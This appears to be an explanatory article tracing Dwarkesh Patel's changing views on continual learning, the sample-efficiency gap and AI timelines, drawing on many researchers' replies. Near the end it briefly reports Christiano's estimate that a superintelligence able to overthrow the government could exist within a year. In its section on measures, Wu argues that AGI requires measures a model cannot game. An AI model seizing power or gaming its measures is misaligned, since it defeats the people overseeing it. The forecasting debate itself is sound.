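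Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to the December essay by arguing that learning could happen across a group of agents rather than within each one. Agents could study their own failures, talk to customers and work out which skill was missing. They could then build practice environments for that skill, train on them and update every copy. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies gathering data, it could still learn faster than a person. He made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

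This fits the idea of a collective brain better than Patel's search for an AI that learns like one employee. But it works best when many copies face the same problem. The biologist's laboratory has only one way of preparing slides and perhaps a few hundred examples to learn from. Patel also objected, in the December Dwarkesh Podcast essay, that it was very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build a human-like learner.

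Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, questioned whether models need continual learning at all when Patel interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said Anthropic's engineers rarely complained that Claude Code lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel replied that programmers are unusual, because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei answered that if reading the code is enough, then the model has learned in minutes, in context, what takes a new engineer months. He described in-context learning as a little weaker and shorter-lived than a person's learning on the job, but thought that it might be enough when combined with the broad knowledge from training. He considered longer contexts an engineering problem, and said Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway.

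For the video editor, Amodei imagined a model that would study Patel's old interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and would ask the staff questions. That is a reasonable way to learn someone's taste when there is a record of it. Amodei is also right that it doesn't matter whether the model gets information from six months on the job or from a file. But few other jobs produce a record as complete as programming does, because a program can't run unless its code is written down.

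### The million-fold gap

By June 2026 Patel had traced the problem to sample efficiency. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is near the top of the range his figures imply. The low end is about 50,000-fold, which is still a very large gap.

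He considers the objection that evolution did the equivalent training for humans. A genome holds about three gigabytes, which is too small to contain the weights of a model that takes up terabytes. He also rejects the hope that larger models will close the gap. In a standard formula for how a model's prediction error falls with scale,

L = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the error, P the number of parameters (weights) and D the amount of training data, while E, A and B are constants. The published exponents are about 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b. When developers split computing power optimally between model size and data, the size term (A/Pᵃ) is about 0.82 times the data term (B/Dᵇ). An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error, which means about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds the figure to ten. This reduction covers only a tiny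 part of the gap, although the formula describes current training methods and does not rule out better ones.

In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, accepts the figure but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". Developers pay for the enormous training run once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Users care how quickly the finished model learns within a session, and Patel agrees that this speed has clearly improved. O'Neill's argument is strong for tasks that many people share, but weaker when the model must learn something specific to one workplace and retain it.

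In his second June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel explains that for an AI to learn a task through repeated practice, a computer must be able to check the result and the developer must be able to reset the task and repeat it thousands of times, as with a coding problem. Anyone can verify that an agent has ordered the right item from Amazon, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitation shops instead, but they can't easily build an imitation election or start-up company, where the result takes months or years and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed. Experience on the job may be the only source of training data for such tasks. Patel says AI companies do almost nothing with that experience, even though serving users takes 30% to 50% of their computing.

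In the September 2026 discussion, Patel asked three researchers what technical obstacle would be to blame if superintelligence had not transformed the world in ten years. Millidge said that models might excel at everything people turn into a benchmark but still fall short in the real world, and that continual learning might also remain unsolved. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to judgement and to models that cannot check their own work well enough, one of the two weaknesses Greenblatt had named. O'Neill wondered how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Only Millidge mentioned continual learning in his opening answer, as one of two problems that would both have to occur.

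Patel still sees the gap in his own office. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), "but it can't be my video editor." This shows that a model without lasting memory can do some of the hardest intellectual work if the problem is well defined and the answer can be checked. It is weaker evidence that an AI editor lacks only memory, since editing also takes taste, skilled use of a computer and the ability to process a lot of video. In 2026, Patel changed his view of the order of events. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AIs to automate AI research first, much as Kokotajlo had argued, so models that cannot learn on the job could help invent continual learning.

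## What does collective learning imply for timelines and takeoff?

Patel has described two routes to takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In the first, which he calls a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, AIs take jobs across the economy, learn from them and pool what they learn. In the second, recursive self-improvement, AIs do the research that produces better AIs, which then do the research faster. Through 2025, Patel expected the main gains to come from AIs learning on the job, after a long wait. By November 2026, he expected gains from AI research to come first, and his predicted dates were years earlier.

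### Learning in jobs

Patel set out the jobs route in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that models that can't learn at work would disappoint employers for years, and that their value would jump once they could learn. If their learning were pooled, one model would improve at every kind of job at once, and Patel thought it might soon become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms. Greenblatt replied that the jump would be slower if such efficient learning took a lot of computation.

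The jump also depends on companies using the models widely, because the models would learn by doing the work. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), the essayist Tom Reed points out that, programming aside, the internet is full of writing about jobs but holds few records of people doing them. Claude, for example, can write compellingly about strategy in the board game Dominion without playing it very well. For some tasks, the information doesn't exist until somebody acts, so even a very efficient learner couldn't learn it beforehand. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed admits that part of this is a guess. His argument is persuasive about selling, politics and management, but much less so about AI research, where most experiments run on computers the AI company already controls.

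Sutskever gave Patel his own version of the jobs route in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models pass hard tests but make mistakes on simple work, and he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, the other for 100, and both do very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are a more extreme version of the first student.

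Sutskever wants to build "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", as The Decoder quotes him. It would know rather little on release and would learn any profession by trial and error in real work. Copies in different jobs could then merge what they had learned, and he expected fast economic growth to follow. On this account, a company could release a superintelligence well before it was good at anything in particular, and the delay would last as long as the trial and error did.

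### What Patel forecast in 2025

In the June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel gave two dates at which he would take an even bet. The first was 2028, for AI that could do a small business's taxes end to end as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing receipts across websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He thought AI's computer use was at about the GPT-2 stage, and getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect this ability by the end of 2026. In another Dwarkesh Podcast essay in June 2026, Patel was still asking why progress on computer use had been so slow.

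Patel's other bet was that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. He offered little argument beyond saying that seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. Kokotajlo commented that he roughly agreed about the taxes but put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028. He argued that once AIs were better programmers than people, research would speed up so much that an idea otherwise due in 2032 might arrive within the year.

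Patel also thought that the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply after 2030. The computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and the supply of chips, electricity and money can't grow that fast for long. If AI took longer than he had bet, he wrote, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated that human-level continual learning was another five to ten years away, a range that includes his earlier date of 2032. He defined AGI there as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and expected it within "the next decade or two".

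In the same essay, Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn, and he expected it to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) counts $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of that year.

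So if revenue is a fair measure of usefulness, usefulness also grew faster than the cautious forecasts predicted. Test scores exceeded the forecasts by a wider margin. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. But $100 billion is still 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the wages Patel was comparing it with. Patel was too pessimistic about the pace, but he was right that models were nowhere near replacing most knowledge workers.

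### Would one company run away with it?

Patel argued in the December Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the first company to achieve continual learning wouldn't pull away from everyone else. It might do so if pooled experience makes a model better and a better model wins more customers. He granted that a complete solution appearing from nowhere would end the race, but he expected continual learning to develop gradually, as in-context learning had. GPT-3 showed that in-context learning was powerful, and researchers were still improving it years later. Patel expected that a company would release a partial version of continual learning, and that rivals would work out how it was done by using it and soon have their own.

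Patel also pointed out that people had predicted user engagement and synthetic data would each give one company a self-reinforcing lead, but competition had instead become fiercer. He thought something kept closing the gaps between companies, perhaps staff changing employers, rumours or reverse engineering.

This argument is stronger for the method than for the experience. A rival that copies the method after six months still has six months less work to learn from, though it can recover some of that by training on the leader's outputs. In his June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel noted that open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, and he thought this kind of copying was the reason. Gradual progress also weakens his June 2025 prediction of a sudden jump in value, because if models slowly get better at learning on the job, employers will see the benefit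 slowly too.

The rest of the case is that extra copies teach the model less and less. Some arithmetic shows how far this goes. Suppose an agent meets a certain kind of problem on one working day in a million. A thousand agents working 250 days a year put in 250,000 working days between them, so the chance that at least one of them meets it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^250,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

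A million agents would meet it about 250 times.

About 12,000 agents would be enough for a 95% chance, so if this were the only rare problem in the job, the other 988,000 would add little. But most jobs have many kinds of rare problem. If there were 10,000 kinds, all equally rare, a thousand agents would meet about 2,200 of them in a year and a million agents would meet practically all of them. Repeat sightings can also help, since a model that needs hundreds of examples learns little from one. Patel's doubt about the millionth consultant is therefore a guess that consulting has few rare problems that matter. That guess would be much less safe for medicine or aircraft maintenance.

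The calculation treats each agent's day as an independent draw, but some rare events, such as financial crashes, affect everyone at once. A million agents who work through the same crash have still seen only one. The calculation also leaves out whether an agent recognises the problem, whether it draws the right lesson, and whether the client lets it share that lesson.

### The reversal of November 2026

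In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay of 26 June 2026, Patel still described the jobs route, but on a faster schedule. He imagined that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model would absorb what the AI had learned. Most improvement would then come from such experience rather than from training before release.

In his 13 November essay, Patel writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now thinks AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years off, and possibly a couple of months. He thinks they would compress so much progress into one year that AIs would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. This is a higher bar than the 95% of knowledge work in his December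 definition, and he expects it sooner.

Some of his evidence comes from inside the AI companies. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent three months embedded at Anthropic. It concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that most of the acceleration was probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. METR's finding bears most directly on whether research is getting faster, since the OpenAI figure measures only how much researchers use the tools and Anthropic was assessing its own work.

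Progress in mathematics seems to have influenced Patel more. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI systems have learned to prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that they solved the prize problem even without these abilities. He also thinks the abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is of little use to them on its own. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, even if nobody can explain why.

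Douglas's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which he thinks people could have invented two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, one of its main components, as a better way to train in parallel and carry information across long sequences. If important advances are often untried combinations of known parts, a tireless system that has read everything should find many of them. But one example picked with hindsight can't show how often advances happen this way.

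This argument uses collective learning differently from the jobs route. A model can connect ideas from distant fields because it has trained on the writing of specialists in all of them, so it draws on the human collective brain. The argument doesn't require the model's copies to merge what they learn after release. Merging would come later, once the automated researchers had produced a model that could learn on the job.

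### Can a researcher without a child's learning ability invent one that has it?

In December 2025 Patel called this idea "super implausible" and compared it to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, he treated it as an open question and promised to return to it.

Patel answered in November that a researcher can invent a learning algorithm without learning like a child, provided the researcher can measure whether one algorithm beats another. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he lists some possible measures. One is how well a model predicts text it has not trained on, which developers already use. Others are how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general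 relativity. The video game test matters most here because it measures quick learning, which current models lack. An automated researcher could use it to test thousands of designs without being a quick learner itself.

That removes the logical objection, and the mathematical results make it easier to believe that models can do the work. But a game that takes a few hours is a poor substitute for six months with Patel's editors. Reed had raised the same difficulty in *The Goodhart Singularity*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could tell which continual learning algorithms were better without testing them on a variety of real problems.

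Cindy Wu, responding to Patel on X, similarly argued that most of the work of making AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and that building those measures takes data. Patel replied that good learning algorithms tend to be general. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code before using them much more widely.

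On data, he cited a study he had funded with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. But the study covers only pretraining. In later training, according to Patel's own June essay on data, hundreds of human experts write examples and marking schemes for each skill, and automated researchers would need some replacement for them.

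A commenter called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day, because Jim did and was seeing nothing of the kind. Patel agreed with much of this and said that models are still worse than people at almost everything. But he claims that being very good at AI research would be enough, because it could produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

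Computing power may be the harder problem. Proofs and small training experiments allow the cheap, repeatable practice that Patel had called for in late June. Full-size training runs don't, because each one ties up a large share of a company's computers. Researchers need these runs to learn whether a trick that works on small models still works on big ones. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dwarkesh Patel makes the case for superintelligence by 2030* (2026), Patel said he could not dismiss compute as a possible bottleneck.

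Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings but became less comfortable with them on reflection. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he suggests that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's speed-up. He adds that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Most people with long timelines doubt the next step, from an AI that is excellent at AI research to one that is excellent at everything, and METR's report has no evidence about that step.

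### How far apart the forecasters are

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, shares many of Patel's premises. A month before Patel's essay, Lambert (2026) predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that models would be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years. He also thought it reasonable to expect pretraining research to be automated in two to three years, at least for choosing designs and data for the current kind of model. Speed and cost per answer are easy to measure, so agents can keep improving them. But he thinks this will make models much cheaper without making them "dramatically different in nature". He and Patel therefore differ mainly over whether faster tinkering will produce a new kind of learner.

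In the last week of November, Patel spoke with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. They disagree about a software-only singularity, in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computers and data. Each improvement makes the next one easier, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that progress would speed up that much. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for so much data would then disappear fairly quickly.

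Other forecasts from that month are hard to compare because they concern different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, makes this complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). His own estimate for 2027 is a somewhat under 50% chance of an AI that can take over AI research. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, a safety researcher, told Patel there was a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

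Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, thirteen years after the earliest date Patel considers plausible for superintelligence. Yet Erdil expects AIs to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, by 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. So it is possible to expect very fast progress on games, including unfamiliar ones, and still think that most of the economy will take much longer to automate.
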